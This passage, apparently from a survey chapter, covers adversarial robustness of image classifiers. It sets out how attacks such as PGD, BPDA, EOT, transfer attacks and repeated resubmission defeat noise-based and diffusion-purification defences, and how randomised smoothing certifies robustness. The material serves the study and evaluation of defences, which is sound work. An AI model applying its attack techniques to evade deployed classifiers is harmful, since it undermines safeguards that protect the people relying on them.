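An attacker can avoid searching through repeated queries by building an adversarial example on a different model and submitting the finished image. Noise at v = 0.01 then works only if it undoes the example itself, because the attacker is not comparing the target model's outputs. Qin and colleagues left these transfer attacks out of their study, arguing that attackers can rarely obtain the target's training data. Byun and colleagues did not expect their defence to stop transfer attacks.

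The Subspace attack is a hybrid that uses gradients from two substitute networks to choose its probes. Against ResNet-50 with v = 0.01, it succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet images, while the six attacks without substitutes succeeded on 7% to 16%. The comparison is rough because the Subspace attack had an L∞ limit and the others had an L2 limit. The Subspace attack's success rate was the same after 5,000 queries as after 20,000.

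Adding the noise to an adversarially trained network reduced the hybrid attack's success rate from 81.6% to 42.4%. That network had misclassified 26% of the pictures before the attack began, which accounts for most of the remaining 42.4%.

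## Purification with diffusion models

A defence that only adds noise can add no more than the classifier tolerates. Diffusion purification can add far more because it removes most of the noise before classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, developers mix photographs with Gaussian noise at, typically, 1,000 different strengths, and the network learns to predict the noise in each mixture. DiffPure starts by mixing the incoming image x with noise of an intermediate strength t:

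x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. The reverse process then takes t small steps back. At each step, the network predicts the noise and subtracts a little of it. DDPM, the standard procedure, also adds a small amount of fresh noise after each subtraction. The classifier labels the final image.

With the usual 100 steps on CIFAR-10, the noisy image is about 9.0 from the original in L2 distance, or a standard deviation of about 0.16 per pixel value. This noise is nearly three times as strong as the uniform noise that lowered the accuracy of Dziedzic and Krishnan's classifier by 23 points. After the reverse process, Liu and Wei's classifier still labelled 86% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.8% without the defence.

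The number of diffusion steps has a recovery window, like the strength of any other perturbation. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that clean accuracy falls as the number of steps rises, while robust accuracy peaks at a moderate number. Purification time is also proportional to the number of steps, and Nie and colleagues said this makes DiffPure unsuitable for real-time use.

Two variants help separate the possible causes of robustness. DDIM adds random noise at the start, but its reverse process is deterministic. A reverse-only purifier applies the denoising steps without adding the initial noise.

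### Distance from the clean image

Nie and colleagues described purification as recovering the clean image from the adversarial one. If this were right, a purifier f would bring an attacked image x + η closer to the original x:

‖f(x + η) − x‖ ≤ ‖η‖

Liu and Wei found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They attacked images using PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255, purified them, and measured their distance from the clean originals. SSIM measures perceived similarity, and identical images score 1.

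| Purifier | L2 distance before | L2 distance after | SSIM before | SSIM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 | 3.64 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.15 | 3.08 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.08 | 2.81 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

On ImageNet, purification increased the average distance from the original images from about 3.5 to 17.7. The attack contributed little to this increase. When Liu and Wei replaced it with random noise of about the same length on CIFAR-10, the DDPM purifier left the images 3.60 from the originals. Images with noise of length 4.0 ended 3.8 from the originals, and those with noise of length 8.0 ended 5.3 away. Purification therefore brought an image closer to the original only if the initial change was several times larger than an ordinary attack.

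These distances rule out a return to the original image, but they don't show that the attack survives purification. A purifier could erase all the attacker's changes and still redraw harmless texture elsewhere, which would increase the distance. Detecting this requires comparing the purified attacked image with the purified clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths its effect into a consistent direction.

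### Resemblance to natural images

Another explanation draws on a proof by Nie and colleagues that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, because strong noise hides the differences between them. On this account, the diffusion model then turns the noisy images back into natural-looking ones, which the classifier can label correctly.

Liu and Wei tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a trained network's internal features for two sets of images. Purification reduced the FID between attacked and clean images, but a smaller FID did not reliably mean greater robustness. When they lengthened the reverse-only process from 20 steps to 150, the FID rose from 0.150 to 0.201, while robust accuracy with the randomness fixed rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. Distances in CLIP's internal representation did not track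 robustness either.

This explanation also has a logical gap, because purified images can match natural images as a set even if purification changes what each one shows. If it turned every attacked cat into a convincing dog and vice versa, the set could match perfectly while every label was wrong.

### A small cluster in a random place

A purifier's output depends on the input image and on all the random noise drawn during purification, which Liu and Wei call ξ. They fixed ξ by setting the random seeds so they could change the image and the noise separately.

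When the noise ξ was redrawn each time, purified versions of the same image lay on average 3.28 from their common centre. When ξ was fixed, purification shrank a neighbourhood of slightly different images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The noise accounted for about 170 times as much of the variation in the output as the differences between the input images did. Purification moved neighbouring images in similar directions under the same noise draw, with an average correlation of 0.93, but the correlation between the directions in which it moved an image under different draws averaged only 0.22.

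Each draw therefore moves the whole neighbourhood to a different place and compresses it. The attacked image ends up far from the clean original but close to where the clean image would have landed under the same draw. In this sense, the purifier does remove most of the attacker's change.

Liu and Wei measure the effect by the compression rate,

CR = ‖f_ξ(x + η) − f_ξ(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f_ξ is the purifier with its randomness fixed. A rate of 0.25 means that purification leaves the two images a quarter as far apart as they were. They average the rate over small random perturbations η, so estimating it requires no attack.

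They then attacked each purifier with its randomness fixed. The table gives the average compression rate and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of steps.

| Purifier and measure | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, compression rate | 0.552 | 0.420 | 0.299 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| DDPM, robust accuracy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
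| Reverse-only, compression rate | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.248 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| Reverse-only, robust accuracy | 0.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| DDIM, compression rate | 0.641 | 0.499 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.241 |
| DDIM, robust accuracy | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 15.6% |

Purifiers with similar compression rates have similar robust accuracies, even if they reach those rates in different ways. For example, DDPM after 150 steps has a compression rate of 0.201 and a robust accuracy of 35.3%, while the reverse-only purifier after 100 steps has a rate of 0.195 and an accuracy of 34.9%.

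The reverse-only purifier never added the initial noise, yet at every purification length it compressed more than DDPM and was more robust. This is evidence against the idea that the initial noise removes the attack. *DiffAttack* attributes the weakness of short purification partly to gradients being easier for the attacker to compute, but short purification also does little to shrink the attack.

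### Predicting robustness from compression

If purification shrinks every perturbation to 0.231 of its size, an attack with a limit of 8/255 reaches the classifier as one of about 1.8/255. Robust accuracy should then equal the share of images that the undefended classifier gets right against this smaller attack. Liu and Wei measured the largest attack each image could withstand, starting from its purified clean version, and used these thresholds to predict each purifier's robust accuracy. For 100 steps, the predicted and measured accuracies were 26.0% and 23.7% for DDPM, 40.9% and 34.9% for reverse-only, and 10.6% and 10.9% for DDIM.

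The prediction may be less reliable on ImageNet. For a DDPM purifier with a compression rate of 0.147, the predicted robust accuracy was 42.2%, but an attack with fixed randomness left only 29.5%. Clean accuracy also differed between the two tests (73.6% and 68.5%), so their settings probably did too. But the attack used BPDA, which is weak against diffusion models, so a better attack would presumably widen the gap between predicted and measured robust accuracy.

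One reason for overprediction is that the average compression rate describes random perturbations, and an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less. Liu and Wei show how such directions arise in a simple model where images follow a Gaussian distribution. The purifier repeatedly moves an image in the direction that most increases its probability. If natural images have variance σ_i² along direction i, a step of size h shrinks a perturbation in that direction by the factor

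CR_i = 1 − h/σ_i²

Suppose images have variance 1 in 40 of the 3,072 directions and variance 0.01 in the rest. With h = 0.001, each step keeps 99.9% of a perturbation in the 40 directions but only 90% in the others. After 100 steps, a random perturbation retains about 10% of its length. A perturbation confined to the 40 directions retains 90%, although a calculation using the average compression rate would give almost zero.

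In a real diffusion model, most of the compression also happens in the reverse process, mainly in directions in which natural images rarely vary, much as JPEG removes small changes from fine detail. When ξ is fixed, the forward process adds the same noise to both images, so it shrinks their difference only to about 0.9 of its original length.

### Robustness that depends on randomness

Liu and Wei measured much lower robust accuracy when they held the randomness fixed. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using PGD with full gradients and a limit of 8/255, and 200 ImageNet images using BPDA with a limit of 4/255. They used BPDA on ImageNet because the full gradient required too much computation.

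| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draws, no averaging | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh random draws, EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Same fixed draw in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The EOT figures are less certain because Liu and Wei had the computing power for only one run of each.

They split the measured robustness into two terms:

Robust[f] = Robust[f_ξ] + Residual

Measured robust accuracy is the sum of the robust accuracy with the randomness fixed, which depends on compression, and a residual that covers whatever else the test measures. Under EOT on CIFAR-10, the measured 59.3% splits into 23.7% and a residual of 35.6 points. This equation is true by definition, so it has no explanatory value without a way to predict the residual.

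Liu and Wei propose that the residual depends on the cosine similarity between the attacker's perturbation and the one PGD finds when given the test draw. In their model, the adversarial directions around an image form a cap, so a perturbation succeeds only if it points closely enough towards the cap's centre. PGD perturbations made for two different draws had an average similarity of 0.08. EOT raised the similarity with the best perturbation to 0.17, so an EOT perturbation of length 1.19 moves the image only about 0.20 in that direction.

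In their tests, the residual fell as the similarity rose. But every real attack made without knowledge of the draw had a similarity below about 0.2, which left the range between 0.2 and a perfect match at 1 untested. Liu and Wei covered this range by mixing the best perturbation with random directions, and the residual again fell smoothly. These results support the geometric explanation, but an attacker could make such mixtures only by already knowing the draw.

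### Knowing part of the random draw

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also independently proposed fixing the randomness, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They gave the attacker the initial noise, the noise from the reverse steps, or both. They then ran 20 steps of PGD with up to ten EOT draws against a DDPM purifier, using 1,024 CIFAR-10 images.

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
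|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise | 45.41% |
| Reverse-process noise | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

When the attacker knew both the initial noise and the noise added in the reverse process, robust accuracy fell by 30 points, more than twice the sum of the reductions from knowing each alone. Either source of randomness can apparently disrupt much of the attack by itself. DDIM, which adds no noise in its reverse process, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. If that noise worked by drowning out the adversarial perturbation, it should have protected the image whether or not the attacker knew its value.

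Liu and colleagues concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly avoid the most effective attack direction and are poor at removing adversarial perturbations. When they plotted the classifier's loss around attacked images, it rose steeply along the direction of the fixed-draw attack but much less along the EOT direction. In adversarially trained networks, by contrast, the loss tends to be flat in every direction.

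This account and Liu and Wei's both give randomness a large role in the defence, but this one gives less weight to the robustness that remains when the random draw is fixed. Liu and Wei also identify a measurable cause of that robustness and show that it varies between purifiers. The fixed-draw accuracies of 16.80% and 23.7% come from different attack settings and test images, and both are well above the undefended classifier's accuracy of roughly zero.

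### Training the purifier on adversarial noise

If ordinary diffusion models are bad at removing attacks, training might improve them. Liu and colleagues' method, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), alternates between two steps. The first searches for a perturbation that makes a fixed classifier mislabel the diffusion model's reconstruction of a noisy image. The second trains the diffusion model to recover the original image despite that perturbation.

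Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, so ADDT reshapes the perturbation before using it. It draws as many Gaussian numbers as there are pixel values, sorts them, and puts the largest where the perturbation was largest, the second largest where it was second largest, and so on. The result keeps the perturbation's pattern but has the values of Gaussian noise. ADDT then mixes it with ordinary random noise.

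Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT) raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Under a stronger attack, with 200 steps and 20 EOT draws, robust accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. Training the DDPM purifier for longer on clean images gave no improvement, so the gain came from the adversarial perturbations. ADDT also improved accuracy when the attacker knew the random draw, which suggests the model removed more of the attack. One trained purifier could protect several classifiers.

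On ImageNet, however, ADDT added only 1.1 points against the standard attack and 0.5 against the stronger one. Liu and colleagues suggest that large images may require bigger models and more training data.

Adding more noise during the reverse process was meant to strengthen the other source of robustness. It raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. It gave no benefit against L2 attacks.

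### Whether fixing the randomness is fair

A real attacker normally has to submit an image before the system draws its noise. A test with fixed randomness gives the attacker information that nobody has at that point. Let q(x′, ξ) be 1 if draw ξ leads to a wrong label for the altered image x′, and 0 otherwise. The two situations allow different maximum success rates:

- Draw known in advance: E_ξ[max over x′ of q(x′, ξ)]
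- Draw unknown: max over x′ of E_ξ[q(x′, ξ)]

An attacker who knows the purifier's random draw in advance succeeds at least as often as one who doesn't, because they can choose a different perturbation for every draw. Suppose a purifier has ten equally likely draws, and each is fooled by a different perturbation that fails on the other nine. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, so a test with known draws gives a robust accuracy of 0%. But an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the draw succeeds only 10% of the time, even with perfect gradients.

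Liu and Wei go too far in attributing the whole residual to gradient masking, because there may be no single small perturbation that fools most draws, however good the search. They also object that EOT is a transfer attack, since it optimises against one set of draws and is then tested on another. That is true, but any attacker who cannot predict the draw has the same limitation.

Liu and colleagues argue that randomness offers some real protection. They gave an attacker 128 known draws of noise and averaged the gradient over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one built for a single known draw. This suggests that no direction works well against every draw, but the attack took just one step and the test covered 128 images. An attack with many steps might have found a perturbation that worked better across the draws.

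The case for fixing the randomness is that nobody knows how close existing attacks come to the best possible one. A high score under EOT may only mean that the attacker averaged too few random draws or took too few steps. Fixing the randomness removes this uncertainty and measures how much the purifier shrinks the attack. It is also a realistic test if an attacker can learn the seed of the system's random number generator.

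Part of the remaining measured robustness reflects weak attacks. Liu and colleagues lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by seven points with a stronger attack, without holding any of the randomness fixed. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging the gradient over all random draws weakens EOT, so their attack concentrates on vulnerable purifications instead.

Randomness also protects much less when an attacker can resubmit. In the ten-draw example, at least one of ten submissions succeeds 65% of the time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) criticises tests that purify each adversarial example only once, and reports that the defence collapses when the evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission.

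Averaging the classifier's output over many purified copies removes most of this risk. Hill and colleagues used about 150 copies with an energy-based purifier, an earlier kind of generative model. EOT is the natural attack on this averaged classifier because the attacker and defender both work with the same average. Their system had 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT. However, averaging requires running a slow purifier many times per image, and the robust accuracy might have been lower if the attack had used full gradients.

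Fixed-draw accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how often a single attack will succeed, but a good way to compare how well purifiers remove attacks.

### The decline from 70.64%

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with an attack limit of 8/255. They computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing every purification step. However, this method only approximates the gradient of the steps the purifier took.

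In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) recommended attacking with PGD and EOT, using gradients computed through the full purification process. They measured DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack at 46.84%. Two earlier purifiers that had looked stronger under BPDA, ADP and GDMP, fell to 33.48% and 24.06%, and a third, DISCO, fell to zero.

BPDA's identity substitute works well against JPEG because compression changes an image only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images, so the gradient at the purified image is a poor guide to how an attacker should change the original.

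Liu and colleagues found another reason for the high early scores. The version of AutoAttack for random defences accepted an adversarial example as soon as the model misclassified it once. Many of those examples had succeeded by luck and failed on the next random draw. After Liu and colleagues changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and choose the one the model classified correctly least often, DiffPure's score under AutoAttack dropped from 62.11% to 56.25%.

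| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws | 48.93% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EOT and full gradients | 46.84% |

In a later evaluation cited by Liu and Wei, Li and colleagues measured 45.83%. The three lowest figures are within about three points of each other, so they are a reasonable estimate of DiffPure's robustness to a single attack when the attacker doesn't know the noise draw. The 16.80% that Liu and colleagues measured with known noise comes from a DDPM purifier with a smaller network, so it isn't directly comparable. That purifier had 47.27% under the attack that left DiffPure with 55.96%.

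In a small experiment in *Keep It Real*, 100 iterations of PGD on 64 correctly classified images reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. Some of the failures may have been chance errors, since a random purifier occasionally causes the classifier to mislabel an image it usually gets right. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that too few random draws can distort the results, and that approximate gradients can make a defence look stronger than it is.

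Recent claims of higher robustness need the same checks. *TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 88.56% on CIFAR-10, but measures it with a 20-step attack that uses a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) adds more noise throughout the process and reports 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. According to *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purification generally does better than adversarial training under AutoAttack, while adversarial training does better under PGD with EOT.

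## Majority votes and certified robustness

Classifying many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common label removes most of the variation between runs of a random defence. If the noise is Gaussian, this vote also makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain length can change the answer.

### What a vote adds

Suppose each noisy copy gets the right label with probability p, independently of the others, and every wrong copy gets the same wrong label. With an odd number n of copies, the vote is right with probability

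P(vote is right) = Σ_{k > n/2} (n choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

If a label has a 60% chance of being predicted for each copy, it has about a 98% chance of winning a majority vote over 101 copies, while a label with a 40% chance per copy has about a 2% chance of winning. Voting therefore increases the lead of whichever label is ahead. It has little effect when the two labels are nearly level, since a 51% chance per copy becomes only 58%.

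Dziedzic and Krishnan tried voting over copies with uniform noise on 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. Sixteen copies were enough for a fairly strong defence, and with 128 copies at the best noise level, accuracy came within 3% of the network's usual 93.5%. In a second test, on 100 images, the attacker optimised against as many noisy copies as the defender used. The vote's accuracy fell to 0%, while a single noisy copy still got the right label about 40% of the time. They argue against voting because it magnifies a noisy network's errors under a strong attack, even though it improves the result when the network does well under a weak one.

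These figures fit the calculation, because an attack that leaves each copy with a 40% chance of the right label will nearly always make the majority vote wrong. But the single copy's advantage holds only if the attacker has one attempt. With three attempts, the attacker would get at least one wrong label 94% of the time.

### Randomised smoothing

Cao and Gong's region voting had no proof behind it, and the first guarantees for noisy votes were looser than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest guarantee possible for Gaussian noise. They start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

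g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If f gives one label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, and p is above one half, then g returns that label for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. R is called the certified radius.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. No attack with an L2 distortion below 0.32 can change g's answer. On CIFAR-10, shifting every pixel value by about 1.5/255 gives an L2 distortion of 0.32, so the guarantee covers L∞ changes only up to about 1.5/255. The noise has an L2 norm of about 13.9, which is 43 times the certified radius.

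A more general formula also uses the share q of the second most common label:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an image even when p is below one half. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the radius is 0.09, while the simpler formula gives no guarantee.

### Why no attack within the radius can succeed

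If the attacker moves the image by δ, the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x + δ instead of x. The defender knows only that f gives label A to a share p of the copies around x. The proof finds, of all classifiers with this property, the one that gives label A to the fewest copies around x + δ, and checks whether A still wins the vote.

For any point z, the ratio of its probability density after the move to its density before is

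exp( (δ·(z − x) − ½‖δ‖²) / σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points far along δ become more common after the move, and points on the other side become rarer. The worst classifier therefore gives label A to the points with the lowest ratios, up to a total share of p, and another label to the rest. The boundary between the two regions is flat and perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Any other arrangement with the same p replaces some of the points labelled A with points that have higher ratios, so label A keeps a larger share after the move.

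The attack moves the centre of the noise towards this flat boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of copies with label A is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with a radius of 0.32, an attack of length 0.2 leaves label A with at least 68% of the copies, and one of length 0.3 leaves it with at least 53%.

The proof holds regardless of how the attacker found δ, even with full access to the weights, exact gradients and unlimited computing power. Gradient masking cannot inflate the result, because calculating it involves no attack. However, the attacker must not be able to predict the noise. The theorem concerns the distribution of noisy copies, so an attacker who knew which draws the system would use could look for a change that wins the vote on those draws.

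If f itself has two classes and a flat boundary, R is the exact distance to the boundary. In that case the vote guarantees robustness but doesn't add any. Extra robustness can come from smoothing a boundary that curves around the wrong class, as in the earlier example, or from a better base classifier.

### Estimating the share

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure has three steps:

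1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Classify a much larger fresh set, typically 100,000, and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If it is above one half, return the label and the radius; otherwise, abstain.

At the same rate of agreement, more copies raise the lower limit and therefore the radius. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.316, close to the ideal 0.32. If 90 of 100 agree, the limit is only about 0.78 and the radius is 0.19.

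The number of sampled copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 220,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million. In the curved-boundary example with σ = 0.05, the vote can withstand a distortion of about 0.39, but 100,000 copies can't certify more than 0.19.

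Certification was slow in 2019, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Returning a label without a radius was much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention with a distortion slightly shorter than the radius, which can make the vote so close that the system usually abstains. The guarantee still holds in that case, but the user gets no answer.

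*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops non-random certificates, objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second objection seems overstated, because cutting the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed to keep the same ceiling. But the chance can never reach zero, and the thousands of passes per image still take substantial computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image, and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up.

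### Making the base classifier accurate under noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one that handles noise poorly yields small radii or none. Noise with σ = 0.25 is far stronger than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network tolerates, so p would usually be low. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images.

Another option is to remove the noise before classification. The base classifier can be any function, so a denoiser D followed by an ordinary classifier also qualifies, and the guarantee applies to f(D(x + ε)). Diffusion models work well here. Multiplying the noisy image by √ᾱ turns it into the kind of mixture a diffusion model has seen in training, provided the step is chosen so that

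σ = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ)

In denoised smoothing, the model predicts the noise and the system subtracts it in a single step. DiffPure takes many steps, which would take a lot of compute to repeat for thousands of copies and would let errors accumulate. To be robust, purification has to remove or disrupt the attack, while denoised smoothing only has to make the classifier accurate on noisy copies of ordinary images, because the proof derives the robustness guarantee from that accuracy.

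The denoiser's mistakes limit how much noise the system can use. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

where ε is now the noise before scaling by σ and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. Any error in the estimate is multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised image grew steadily with σ. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues retrained it on draws of noise chosen to make the denoised image especially hard to classify, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

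### Certified accuracy in practice

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike robust accuracy, it cannot fall when someone invents a better attack. Sun, Mao and Vechev tested denoised smoothing with 10,000 copies per image in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). The table compares their ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues (2019). Radii are L2 lengths, and the column for radius 0 gives accuracy without an attack.

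| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise (2019) | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| Trained on noise (2019) | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| Denoising first (2025) | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoising first (2025) | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Denoising first, σ chosen per image (2025) | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

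Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 37% to 52.4% at the same noise level. The newer system also uses a much stronger classifier, so the gain is not due to denoising alone. Certified accuracy is zero at radius 2.0 because the number of noisy copies sampled limits the radius that can be certified. For σ = 0.5, that limit is 1.9 with 100,000 copies and 1.6 with 10,000.

Weak noise works better at small radii, but only strong noise can certify large ones. Sun and colleagues therefore let the system choose the noise level σ for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the system applies smoothing to it as well. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ stays fixed and the radius within which the label does. The probabilities that either guarantee fails are added together. Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

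This is a compromise between the two noise levels and does not beat the better one at any radius above zero in the table. On ImageNet, the denoising system with σ fixed at 0.5 did better up to radius 1.5, and the one with σ fixed at 1.0 did better at radius 2.0. The gains that Sun and colleagues emphasise are over an earlier method that also varies σ.

Another use of voting also shows that it magnifies the leading label. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compared one vote with five in two diffusion-based systems on 250 ImageNet images. Five votes raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The paper attributes the rise to easy images, on which voting makes the correct label even more common. Losses on hard images may explain the fall in clean accuracy, because if the votes were independent, five votes would raise an 80% chance of the right label to 94% but lower a 40%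 chance to 32%.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found a similar split in training, where existing methods improved the average radius over all test images but consistently made the model less robust on hard ones. Many papers use this average to summarise progress. But σΦ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a classifier can raise the average by becoming slightly more certain about easy images. Certified accuracy at several radii is a fairer measure.

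### Small L∞ changes in many dimensions

The radii in the table are smaller than they look. An L2 distortion of 1.0, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by only 0.66/255. The L∞ limit of 4/255 used in many ImageNet tests allows an L2 distortion of up to 6.1. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with 100,000 noisy copies would require noise with σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

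CIFAR-10 results allow a rough comparison with purification. An L∞ limit of 8/255 permits an L2 distortion of up to 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 7.3% of images at an L2 radius of 1.75 with σ = 1.0, or 8.8% with σ chosen per image. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46% to 49% under good adaptive attacks with the L∞ limit. The certificate covers a harder case, since it also applies to changes of the same L2 size concentrated in a few pixels, but the gap shows how much accuracy a defence can lose in exchange for a guarantee.

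Other noise distributions do not solve this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that if noise guarantees an L∞ radius for every base classifier, its standard deviation must grow at least as fast as √D at nearly every pixel. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, found that the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks as 1/√D for a wide class of noise distributions. Among generalised Gaussians, ordinary Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best.

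Higher resolution partly offsets this. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 picture cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large as on a 56 by 56 picture. The L2 length of a fixed change to every pixel is also four times as large at the higher resolution. If the extra pixels add little new information, the certified L∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking.

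The claimed dimension limit for L2 attacks does not tighten as the dimension D grows if σ is fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the radius with a factor of 5/√D. This factor multiplies a typical length of the noise, which is about σ√D for Gaussian noise, so D cancels and the bound is about 5σ, little more than the sampling ceiling.

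### Class regions that shrink under noise

Smoothing can also erase a class that the base classifier recognises. Suppose the ball of radius 20 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example held the true class instead of the wrong one. Once σ exceeds 0.36, most noisy copies fall outside the ball, even for the image at its centre. If the base classifier gives everything outside the ball one other label, the smoothed classifier never returns the true class.

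*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this for ball-shaped and cone-shaped regions. As the noise level σ rises, the certified radius first grows, because σ is a factor in its formula, then falls to zero as the class region vanishes. Narrower regions vanish at lower noise levels. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius peaked at a σ between 0.5 and 1.0. Adding noise therefore cannot keep enlarging the radius, even with unlimited samples.

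### How cautious the certificate is

The radius is the best possible if p is the only thing known about the base classifier, but the vote may be much more robust than the radius indicates. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the wrong class occupies a thin slab centred on the image. If the slab contains 45% of the noisy copies, p is 0.55 and the certified radius is only 0.13σ. But moving the image in any direction cannot increase the slab's share of the copies, so no attack, however large, can change the vote.

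*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues on these grounds that the known limits come from current certification methods rather than from smoothing itself. For example, knowing how p varies as the image changes can justify a larger radius. This could narrow the gap between the certified and the true radius, but it would not help where noise has already made the class unrecognisable. For now, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing scales to larger datasets and models than exact verification does, and gives better certified accuracy.

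## Perturbing prompts to language models

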